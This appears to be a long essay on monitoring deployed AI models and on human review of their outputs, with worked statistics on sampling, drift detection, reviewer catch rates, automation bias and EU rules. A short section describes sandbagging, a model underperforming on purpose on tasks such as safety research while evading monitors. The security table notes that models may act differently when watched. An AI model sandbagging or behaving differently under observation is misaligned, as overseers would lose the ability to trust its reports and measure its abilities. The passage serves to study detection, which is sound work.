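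Σⱼ wⱼ × (1/nⱼ) × Σₖ zₖ × pₖ/qₖ

Here wⱼ is the share of all outputs in group j, and nⱼ is the number of labels from that group, which is proportional to wⱼ. For each labeled output k, zₖ is 1 if the output is wrong and 0 if it is correct. The weight pₖ/qₖ is the output's chance of selection under random sampling within its group, divided by its actual chance of selection.

In an invented example, code makes up 60% of a chatbot's outputs, and 10% of both the code and the non-code outputs are doubtful. The evaluator gives doubtful outputs 40% of the labels, four times their share, so each labeled one gets a weight of 0.25. The other 90% of outputs get 60% of the labels, so each labeled one gets a weight of 1.5.

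| Group | Doubtful outputs labeled | Of these, wrong | Other outputs labeled | Of these, wrong | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 120 | 24 | 180 | 1 | 2.5% |
| Everything else | 80 | 8 | 120 | 0 | 1.0% |

For code, the estimate is (24 × 0.25 + 1 × 1.5) / 300 = 0.025. The overall error rate is

0.6 × 0.025 + 0.4 × 0.010 = 0.019

Without weighting, the 33 errors among 500 labels would have given an error rate of 6.6%. If doubtful outputs are wrong 16% of the time and the others 0.44% of the time, the weighting alone makes 500 labels about as informative as 1,000 labels of randomly chosen outputs.

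Marsigli and Lopez de Haro tested the method on six datasets. On a private dataset where the model was wrong only 0.44% of the time, the mean squared error of the estimate was 6.32 times lower than with random sampling, so 500 labels were as good as about 3,160 random ones. On credit defaults, where 19% of predictions were wrong, the mean squared error was only 1.42 times lower. The combined method wasn't always best. With 80 labels on a set of handwritten digits, it reduced the mean squared error by a factor of 2.20, while importance sampling alone reduced it by a factor of 3.44. These figures come from selected settings in a larger grid, so a company that has to choose its settings in advance may gain less.

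All six models were classifiers with a fixed list of answers. With a chatbot, the main risk is confident error. If a model always wrongly names Columbus as Ohio's capital in 1811, checking whether its answers agree won't catch the error. The estimate is still right on average, provided every output has some chance of selection, but such errors can make it very unstable. If the evaluator in the example gave the unsuspicious 90% of outputs only a tenth of the labels, each labelled output in that group would count nine times, and a single error among them would add 1.8 points to the estimate.

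### Correcting an automatic judge

A second language model can grade every output for little money, but its grades contain errors too. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) showed in *Prediction-Powered Inference* how to combine many cheap grades with a few human labels:

(1/N) × Σᵢ jᵢ + (1/n) × Σₖ (eₖ − jₖ)

The first part is the share of N outputs that the judge calls wrong, with j equal to 1 for "wrong" and 0 for "correct". The second part measures the judge's average error on n outputs that people have also labeled, where e is 1 if the person found the output wrong. Adding the two parts removes the judge's bias.

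Suppose the judge calls 2.6% of 20,000 outputs wrong. People label another 500 at random and find 10 errors, while the judge reports those 10 and two more that are not errors. The correction is −2/500, or −0.4 points, so the estimate is 2.2%. Its margin of error is about 0.6 points, half of what the 500 human labels would give by themselves. (With only two disagreements, the margin itself is rough.)

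The judge has to be very good for this to help. If it disagreed with people on eight of the 500 outputs (seven false alarms and one missed error), it would agree with them 98.4% of the time, but the margin would be 1.1 points, hardly better than with no judge. The agreement rate is a misleading way to choose a judge because, when only 2% of outputs are wrong, a judge that approves everything agrees with people 98% of the time.

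A poor judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as the human labels are a random sample of the same traffic. The labels must also be accurate, since the method treats them as correct. A correction calculated last month may be wrong this month. For example, if a new version of the chatbot makes errors that the judge also makes, the judge may count fewer errors while the real number rises, and only new human labels will reveal the increase.

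### Three kinds of change

Sometimes labels arrive too late to be useful. A tax office may take a year to reject a deduction, and a hospital has to wait two weeks to check a prediction that a patient will survive that long. Researchers have therefore looked for warning signs in the requests and outputs.

How well this works depends on what has changed. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three cases. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for a given input stays the same, as when a hospital starts to treat older patients. In label shift, some outcomes become more common, as flu does in winter, but patients with a given outcome look the same as before. In concept drift, the right answer for a given input changes, for instance because of a new medical guideline.

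Software can detect many changes in the inputs without labels by comparing this month's requests with last month's. This comparison can miss concept drift, where the correct answers to the same requests change. If the home-office deduction changes on 1 January, people may ask about it in the same words as before, and a model that gives last year's amount will be just as confident.

### Disagreement as a warning

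Changes in a model's inputs don't always hurt its performance, so an alarm for every change would often be unnecessary. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui et al., 2025) proposes D3M, a method meant to raise an alarm only for harmful changes. It relies on variants of a model that agree on familiar inputs but may disagree on unfamiliar ones.

The developer trains a classifier whose last layer is a probability distribution over possible layers. Drawing from this distribution gives many variants of the classifier. For each of many batches of familiar inputs that the model didn't train on, the software measures how often each variant disagrees with the main model and records the highest rate. After deployment, it finds the highest rate for each batch of new inputs in the same way, and raises an alarm if that rate is among the top 10% of the recorded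 values.

For example, if the highest rate was below 12% in 900 of 1,000 familiar batches, a new batch with 15% would set off the alarm. When nothing has changed, about one batch in ten will set it off by chance. A company can choose a stricter limit.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three changes known to reduce accuracy. The table shows how often it noticed, in percent.

| Inputs per batch | Heart patients at other hospitals | New set of small photos | Tissue slides from other hospitals |
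|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38 | 40 | 89 |
| 20 | 25 | 45 | 93 |
| 50 | 69 | 74 | 99 |

Results on the heart data varied widely from run to run, with a standard deviation of 33 points for batches of 50. An older method, Detectron, did better in most of these tests, but it needs the original training data and has to fine-tune a model during monitoring.

Nguyen and colleagues also used hospital records to predict whether patients would die within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 stayed about as accurate in later years, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the test data, accuracy fell and D3M detected the drop.

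The theory behind D3M requires that the right answers stay the same, that the inputs don't change too much, and that disagreement rises enough. The first condition excludes concept drift. Nguyen and colleagues proved their guarantees for an idealized version with only two classes. D3M itself needs a fixed list of classes and access to the model's last layer.

For a chatbot, software could instead compare its answers with other models' answers by meaning and watch for a rise in disagreement. A rise may reveal that users have moved to unfamiliar topics, but D3M's guarantees don't cover this method. It would also miss errors that the models share, such as an outdated tax rule they all learned.

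### A monitor that barely moved

A model's own confidence is another possible drift signal. If confidence is calibrated, its average equals the accuracy, so one minus the average estimates the error rate without labels.

Shakhovska and colleagues tested such a signal on messages from eleven Telegram channels that report on war. They trained a text classifier on messages from January 2026 to predict which ones people would forward most, then applied it unchanged to messages from later months. The monitor in this table is one minus the classifier's average confidence. The drift score shows how easily another classifier could tell each later month's messages from January's, with 0 meaning not at all.

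| Month | Monitor | True error rate | Drift score |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.212 | 0.134 | 0.198 |
| February | 0.232 | 0.240 | 0.403 |
| March | 0.247 | 0.275 | 0.746 |
| April | 0.242 | 0.309 | 0.646 |
| May | 0.242 | 0.346 | 0.572 |

The true error rate rose by 21 points, while the monitor's figure rose by 3 points. The classifier was underconfident by about 8 points in January and overconfident by about 10 by May. An operator who read the monitor's May figure as an error rate would have expected 24% of predictions to be wrong, but 35% were. After March, the monitor's figure and the drift score both fell while errors kept rising.

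Shakhovska and colleagues count the monitor as a success because it tended to be higher in months with more errors, with a rank correlation of 0.60. Five months is very little data for such a claim, since a random order would give a correlation at least this high about one time in six. On Reddit posts about climate, the correlation over five years was 0.90, but the monitor again moved by only 3 points while the error rate rose by 19. A signal like this can justify labeling a new sample, as the jump in February would have done, but it can't replace the labels because it doesn't show how much worse the model has become.

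More elaborate methods are designed to learn the relation between drift and accuracy. One of them, ATC, uses labeled data to set a confidence threshold so that the share of cases above it equals the model's accuracy. If the model is right on 90% of the labeled cases, and 90% of all labeled cases have a confidence above 0.6, the threshold is 0.6. If only 82% of next month's cases are above it, the estimated accuracy is 82%. ATC would probably have failed on the Telegram data too, since confidence fell much less than accuracy.

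Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Evaluate* that methods like ATC need new tuning for every model. Their method learns from a pool of models how different shifts in the data affected accuracy, then applies this to a new model. They developed it for image classification and for turning questions into database queries. The method compares new requests with the new model's training data, which users of a commercial chatbot usually don't have.

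### The case for formal tests in medicine

Dolin and colleagues argue that developers of medical AI should replace occasional manual checks with statistical tests whose error rates are known. They cite a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release. Patients may already have been harmed by the time doctors notice that a tool has become worse.

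One proposal for monitoring an AI tool in a hospital is to test first whether the data have changed. If they have, the next steps are to test whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance the hospital chose beforehand, and to identify the patients most affected. The tolerance is important because, with millions of records, even a trivial change is statistically significant. Identifying the affected groups is important because average performance can stay the same while the tool gets worse for older patients and better for younger ones.

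This order has a weakness that follows from the distinction Dolin and colleagues draw between kinds of change. If the first test checks only inputs, it can miss a new guideline that makes the tool's advice wrong. They therefore include a separate test for concept drift, but it needs labels.

The second test can also be falsely reassuring because it assumes that performance is acceptable until the data show otherwise. A hospital with few labels will therefore rarely get an alarm. Suppose the tool used to be wrong 2% of the time and the hospital tolerates 3%. Ten errors in 500 new cases would raise no alarm but would be compatible with an error rate of up to 3.4%. A more cautious hospital could require evidence that the rate is below 3% before continuing to use the tool, which would take more labels.

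A hospital that monitors many groups will also get some false alarms by chance. If it runs 20 independent tests each week, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it will get at least one in 64% of weeks when nothing is wrong. Dolin and colleagues recommend statistical corrections for this. They deliberately exclude language models because monitoring is still unsolved even for tools that only predict a diagnosis or a risk. The argument applies at least as strongly to chatbots, where people often disagree about the correct label.

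### What practitioners say is missing

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reviews the field for NIST, the US standards institute. The report, published in March 2026 as AI 800-4, draws on 87 papers and on three workshops held in April and May 2025, with 33, 26 and 157 attendees. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements into six categories of monitoring. The table gives one problem for each category.

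| Category | What it measures | A reported problem |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Few reliable answers to compare outputs with |
| Operational | Whether the service runs steadily | Logs scattered across machines |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Mostly unhappy users respond to surveys |
| Security | Exposure to attacks and misuse | Models may behave differently when watched |
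| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and rules | Little tracking of breaches of terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Harm spread thinly over thousands of people |

Several problems affect all six. Attendees complained that there are no trusted standards for what to measure, and that it is unclear what to do when a monitor finds something odd. Developers often don't know how customers use their models, and customers can't see inside the models. Detailed logs can also expose private information. One attendee said people in practice ignore the uncertainty of monitoring results, which is worrying given how little 500 labels can detect.

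The report collects opinions and published remarks, so it doesn't show how common each problem is. Its literature search ended in June 2025, before much of the recent growth in the use of agents.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings overrepresent unhappy users, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to use them as free labels. They can also miss confident, plausible errors, the errors most important to find in monitoring, because a user who believes a wrong answer has no reason to complain about it.

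### Learning what people ask without reading their chats

To sample by domain, a company needs to know what people currently use its model for, but it can't let staff read everyone's conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin et al., 2024) describes Anthropic's method for handling this. A language model summarizes each conversation and leaves out personal details. Software then groups similar summaries, a model gives each group a title, and the system removes groups that contain too few people. Analysts see only the titles and sizes of the remaining groups.

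Clio can detect a new kind of task soon after it becomes popular, because nobody has to list the topics in advance. An evaluator can then add the task to the domains and start labeling answers. But Clio only counts conversations and doesn't check whether the answers were right. Its rule for protecting small groups also hides rare tasks, for which a company is least likely to have a success rate.

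Rao and colleagues quote Tamkin and colleagues on further limits of Clio. It can't determine for certain what a user intended, and patterns from one AI system may not hold for another. More detailed groups are more useful but protect privacy less.

### Tests from outside

People without access to a company's logs can still monitor its chatbot by asking it questions. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first report from a benchmark by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. The charity's staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. They marked the answers to 22 questions by hand for factual accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

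Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive civic questions. But some presented outdated information as current, and several gave rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Monitoring without labels is likely to miss these errors, because a rule can change while the question stays the same.

Repeating the same questions rules out a change in the mix of requests as the cause of a change in the share of correct answers. It also reveals errors that come and go. If a chatbot gets a question wrong on one day in ten, a single test will probably miss the error, but 70 daily tests should find it about seven times.

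However, we can learn little about other questions from even 70 answers to each of 22 questions. Full Fact also publishes its questions and the models' answers, so a developer could correct its model's answers to those questions without improving anything else.

In August 2026, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake images and false claims then circulating online, before and after it published articles about them. Several chatbots gave misinformation both times, so a published correction wasn't enough to prevent the error.

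Outside audits can also reveal domains that a company should sample separately. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* tested six commercial chatbots on questions about current news from six regional BBC services. The chatbots did worse in Hindi. Nine of the ten websites they cited most were mainly in English, although only one of the six services publishes in English.

### Weaker work that monitors could miss

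People who monitor models usually treat a failed task as evidence that the model couldn't do it. But a model might perform below its ability on some tasks without any sign of this in its answers. Rao and colleagues list this possibility, called sandbagging, as an example of what security monitoring covers.

An overall success rate would be a poor way to find underperformance on one kind of task. Suppose a coding model could complete 60% of a company's tasks, but completes only 50% of those described as safety research. If these make up 5% of all tasks, the overall rate is only half a percentage point lower than it could be.

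Comparing matched tasks that differ only in their stated purpose is much more sensitive, but it still takes about 390 tasks for each purpose to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size. The evaluator must also suspect beforehand that the stated purpose matters.

If a model's performance depends on a task's stated purpose, its success rate on one task may not carry over to an equally difficult task with a different purpose.

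### Post-market monitoring in the EU

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to set up a post-market monitoring system in proportion to the risks. They must write a monitoring plan, then collect and analyze data on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. The data may come from the organizations that use the system or from other sources. Providers must also report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning about them.

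Organizations that use a high-risk system must monitor how it operates, inform the provider of risks, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts.

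A company that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a hiring tool can become the provider of a high-risk system, and then has to monitor a model it did not build. A general-purpose chatbot isn't high-risk just because someone could use it to sort job applications. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, which include tracking and reporting serious incidents.

The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to state their accuracy in the instructions for use, but Article 72 sets no sample size or margin of error for checking it later. A provider that states an accuracy of 98% and labels 500 outputs a year would miss a fall to 97% more than half the time.

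## Human review of outputs

A person who reads an output before it reaches the user can correct errors before they do harm, whereas monitoring usually finds them afterward. A company can have people review everything, a random sample, or only the outputs with low confidence or high stakes. Reviewing everything doesn't depend on the model's confidence, but at $5 a check it costs $50,000 for 10,000 outputs. Selective review is cheaper, but it relies on confidence to find the outputs worth checking.

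### When a check is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that an output is correct, L the loss if a wrong output goes out, and c the cost of a check. The catch rate d is the share of errors that a reviewer finds and fixes. Without a check, the expected loss is (1 − p)L. With a check, the company pays c and still loses (1 − d)(1 − p)L on average, because the reviewer misses some errors. Checking is cheaper when

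d × (1 − p) × L > c

That is, the catch rate times the probability of an error times the loss has to exceed the cost of checking. If an error costs $200, a check costs $5 and reviewers catch 80% of errors, the company should check an output when

1 − p > 5 / (0.8 × 200) = 0.031

so anything less than about 97% likely to be correct goes to a person. The threshold depends heavily on the stakes.

| Loss from an error | Check outputs below |
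|---|---|
| $5 | Never check |
| $20 | 69% |
| $200 | 97% |
| $2,000 | 99.7% |

### Overconfidence near the threshold

The rule depends on the real probability that an output is correct, but the company has only the model's confidence. Suppose the model gives a confidence of 97% to outputs that are right 90% of the time. The rule leaves them unchecked, because at a real 97% the expected cost would be $6.20 with review and $6.00 without it. But at 90%, each unchecked output has an expected loss of 0.1 × $200 = $20, while review would reduce the expected cost to $5 + 0.2 × 0.1 × $200 = $9. Relying on the model's confidence therefore costs the company an expected $11 on every such output.

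In selective review, miscalibration does no damage unless it puts an output on the wrong side of the threshold. If a model gives 60% confidence to answers that are right 30% of the time, a threshold above 60% still sends them to a reviewer. But high stakes require a threshold close to 100%, and many models give most of their answers confidences in that range, whether or not the answers are right. For tasks nobody listed in advance, the company also has no labels to check whether answers given 97% confidence are right 97% of the time. Selective review therefore still depends on good calibration, even though it was meant to work without it.

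If reviewers have time for exactly 100 checks a day and every error costs the same, confidence scores only need to put outputs in the right order, because reviewers can check the 100 with the lowest confidence. When some errors cost more than others, reviewers also need accurate probabilities. A $2,000 contract at 98% confidence has an expected loss of $40, so reviewers should check it before a $200 invoice at 90%, which has an expected loss of $20. If the contract's true probability of being correct is 99.5%, its expected loss is only $10 and the invoice should come first.

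Random checks sample outputs regardless of confidence. Suppose people check 200 random outputs from those that the rule let through at 97% confidence. If the confidence is accurate, about six are wrong, and reviewers who catch 80% of errors find about five. If the real figure is 90%, about 20 are wrong and they find 16. The company then learns, for $1,000, that its threshold is too low. But random checks stop few errors, since checking 2% of all outputs stops only 1.6% of the errors. They also miss errors that reviewers can't recognize.

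### Choosing a threshold from labeled outputs

A company can measure the error rate at each possible confidence threshold instead of relying on the confidence as a probability. A risk-coverage curve plots the share of outputs above the threshold (coverage) against the share of those outputs that are wrong (risk). This table gives the curve for the ten invented answers used earlier to illustrate ECE.

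| Answers released without review | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence of 0.9 | 40% | 0% |
| Confidence of 0.7 or more | 80% | 25% |
| All | 100% | 30% |

If every answer had a confidence of 0.7, the company could release either all ten, with a risk of 30%, or none. The area under the curve (AURC) summarizes the curve in one number, and lower is better. Wu and colleagues point out that AURC, like AUROC, depends only on the order of the confidences.

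The curve can still mislead someone who uses it to decide which outputs to review, because it shows the average risk across all released outputs. If outputs with confidence above 0.8 are wrong 3% of the time, those just above 0.8 may be wrong 10% of the time, and a $5 check on them would save more than it costs.

A single threshold also doesn't account for the reviewer's ability. Suppose a model has 0.7 confidence in both a tax formula and a guess about which of two advertisements will sell more. An accountant might get the formula right 95% of the time, while a marketing manager might do no better than 55% on the advertisements, so only the formula is worth passing on. Learning to defer, which *ComplLLM* (2026) lists among the ways to build human expertise into AI systems, trains software to make this choice using cases that both a model and a person have answered. The software sends a new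 case to the person when her expected advantage is worth the cost. This requires records of how people perform on each kind of case, so it is hardest to apply to tasks that weren't listed in advance.

### A conformal threshold

A threshold that worked on one set of labeled outputs may have worked partly by luck. Conformal methods correct for this and give an exact guarantee. In one version, called conformal risk control, the company first chooses α, the largest acceptable probability that an output is wrong and goes out unreviewed. It then labels n randomly chosen outputs. For each threshold λ, it counts E(λ), the number of labeled outputs that were wrong and had a confidence of at least λ. Finally, it picks the lowest λ for which

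(E(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

and sends everything below λ to a person. With 999 labels and α = 2%, the company can tolerate 19 errors above the threshold. The guarantee is

Pr(the next output is wrong and goes out unreviewed) ≤ α

provided that the labeled outputs and the next one are exchangeable, which means that they could equally well have arrived in any other order. Random draws from the same source meet this condition.

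We can see why this works by adding the next output to the 999 and finding the lowest threshold with at most 20 errors above it among all 1,000. This new threshold can't be higher than the company's, because the next output adds at most one error to the company's 19. So if the next output is wrong and goes out unreviewed, it is one of the 20 or fewer errors above the new threshold. Any of the 1,000 outputs was equally likely to come last, so the chance that the next output is an unreviewed error is at most 20 in 1,000.

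The guarantee holds even if the model's confidence is uncalibrated or uninformative, but poor confidence estimates mean people have to review more outputs. If the model is wrong on 10% of outputs and its confidence is pure noise, the method releases only about a fifth of the outputs and sends the rest to people.

The 2% refers to all outputs, not just released ones. If only 40% go out unreviewed, as many as 5% of those may be wrong. The guarantee is also marginal. Suppose 5% of requests concern tax, 20% of the tax answers are wrong and go out unreviewed, and the figure for everything else is 1%:

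0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0195

The threshold meets its target overall, even though results for tax users are ten times worse than the target. The company can set a separate threshold for tax if it has enough tax labels, but no method can usefully guarantee the target for every kind of task that someone might later define.

If tax questions rise to 30% of requests in April, the overall figure becomes

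0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.067

The labeled outputs came from the usual mix and the new ones don't, so they are no longer exchangeable and the guarantee lapses.

Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only which outputs reach a reviewer. Suppose the model gets 100 of 1,000 outputs wrong and 20 of those errors go out unreviewed. Catching the other 80 depends on the reviewer. If the reviewer catches 80% of them, 16 more get through, for a total of 36, or 3.6% of all outputs.

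### How many errors reviewers catch

How often people catch an AI's errors depends heavily on the kind of error. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly read from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they controlled where the errors were. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required applying the task's rules, even though the rules appeared on every screen.

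With a catch rate of 31%, the threshold in the $200 example falls from 97% to 92%. Outputs between those thresholds are as risky as before, but this reviewer catches too few errors to be worth $5. A specialist who charged $15 and caught 95% of errors would be a better choice for any output less than about 92% likely to be correct.

Reviewers can also make correct outputs wrong. In one of Beck and colleagues' tables, the AI's figure was right, but recognizing this required knowing two ways to count emissions from electricity, and only 21% of participants accepted it. The review rule leaves out these mistakes. If reviewers wrongly change 2% of correct outputs, and each such change also costs $200, the 97% threshold falls to about 94.5%.

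Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference to their accuracy. Some participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer incorrect figures but also fewer correct ones, so their accuracy didn't suffer. People with unfavorable views of AI caught more errors than enthusiasts.

A company can measure the share of errors its reviewers catch by planting known errors among the outputs. If reviewers find 40 out of 50, the catch rate is 80%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The planted errors have to resemble the real ones, because reviewers who find most swapped digits may miss most misapplied tax rules.

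### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms, both known from aviation. In one, people overlook problems the machine doesn't flag, and in the other, they act on its wrong advice.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, treats an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of the effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category.

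| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Since the radiologists could rate most mammograms correctly, the wrong suggestions must have led them away from many right answers. The AI was simulated, and a hospital would probably not keep using a product that was wrong on 30% of cases, so the experiment doesn't show how often this harms patients.

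AI errors can still mislead reviewers who have been trained to look for them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only in the cases that contained them, the drop in those cases was about 28 points. About 70% of each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

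The rate of automation bias varies a good deal. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) classifies 9.0% of responses from members of the American public as automation bias, compared with 3.9% of those from US Army cadets at West Point. The cadets were less likely to follow wrong advice, but no more likely to accept correct advice.

A better model may also make its reviewers less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. Suppose a model improves from 90% to 97% accuracy, but its reviewers relax and catch 40% of its errors instead of 80%. Errors that reach users then fall only from 2% to 1.8% of all outputs.

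Results from hospitals are mixed. *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that junior doctors edited AI-written summaries of hospital stays less than summaries by physicians, even though senior doctors found more errors in the AI's drafts. By contrast, *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a trial of AMIE, a medical model, in which general cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of its responses. They usually spotted these errors, and cardiologists' assessments contained fewer errors overall when they had AMIE's help. I expect review to work best under conditions like these, where the reviewer knows the subject and has time to look.

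### What people infer from an explanation

Users who see only a chatbot's answer have to decide for themselves whether to check it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) tested how well people do this with 301 participants. Each participant read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. Participants did not see the models' own confidence, which came from token probabilities.

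| Model and questions | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People did only slightly better than chance at telling the models' right answers from wrong ones. The models had a fairly good signal of which answers were right, but people didn't see it. On the multiple-choice questions, people also greatly overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations raised their trust without improving their ability to tell which answers were right.

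The researchers then had the models write explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and people adjusted their estimates accordingly. When the researchers kept only the estimates where the wording matched the model's confidence, people's calibration and discrimination both improved, but their own answers to the questions did not. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants who overruled the model were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They could recognize a doubtful answer but had no better one, so passing the question to an expert would have made more sense.

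The models were right only 50% to 63% of the time because they are old and the researchers chose questions with a wide range of confidence. Still, if a model's confidence has an AUROC of 0.75 and a user's impression has 0.59, software should use the model's confidence to choose which outputs to send for review.

### Do people and AI together beat either alone?

People review a model's outputs on the assumption that a person and a model together do better than the model alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but did worse than whichever performed better alone, people or AI, by 0.23 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39).

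The average combines gains and losses. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues give an example from an experiment that used the same procedure for different tasks. At detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with the AI's advice 69%, so human review would have reduced accuracy even if it were free. At identifying birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81%, and people with the AI's advice 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a subject well also know when to overrule the AI.

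Showing people the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. This fits experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, in which better confidence signals improved people's trust but not their answers.

One of several replies to the pessimistic reading, made in *Confirmation bias* (2025), is that the loss disappeared when the analysis included only the studies from 2022 and 2023. Newer evidence doesn't continue that trend. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find and analyze 420 papers, nearly all new and all on generative AI. Combinations of people and AI again beat people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of the two alone, this time by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few studies tested the AI alone. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although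 this is a correlation.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) argues that the experiments gave people little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. Only 10 of the 74 papers in the original analysis included conditions in which participants were told the right answers. When people got explanations from the AI but no feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, though the interval for this figure included zero. No study varied feedback at random, so other differences between the experiments may be responsible. Feedback is easy to try, since a company that plants errors can tell its reviewers afterward which ones they missed.

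Combining separate answers may also work better than having one party check the other. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for about 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and models were more accurate than either alone, because the two made different errors. A reviewer can keep her judgment partly independent by writing down her own answer before seeing the model's. This is practical for a diagnosis but not for a report that takes a day to write.

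### More output than people can review

Even good reviewers have limited time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked them to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured in merged pull requests. (A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged.) By the end of the study, AI contributed to about 90% of pull requests. The number of pull requests had more than tripled, while the number of reviewers had grown by half.

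| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Each reviewer's load doubled, but the typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month. The additional reviews were approvals without comments. Reviewers may have read carefully before giving some of these approvals, but a catch rate estimated before the load increased is unlikely to hold afterward. If reviewers catch 80% of errors when they comment and 20% when they approve without comment, human review would have caught 41% of all errors at first and 26% by the end.

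He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-assisted change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Automated review may have made up for the missing human attention, or the code may have needed less attention. But these measures can miss defects that surface later, and the study covers one unusually enthusiastic company.

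*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that in open-source projects for AI research, human review tends to decline as signs of automation increase. Changes with traces of AI use were typically about 8 percentage points less likely to get a human review, but the gap vanished when the analysis weighted by contributor, so a few very active accounts may explain it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and found no sign that using AI for reviews had solved their problems with volume. Its interviews suggest that teams often adopt AI review because they already have too much to read.

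A company short of reviewers can't apply the $5 rule as it stands, because each check takes time away from checking other outputs. It has to review only the outputs with the largest expected savings, which requires probabilities it can compare across tasks.

### Approving an agent's requests

With coding agents, the user reviews actions instead of finished work. By default, Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent proceed without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often.

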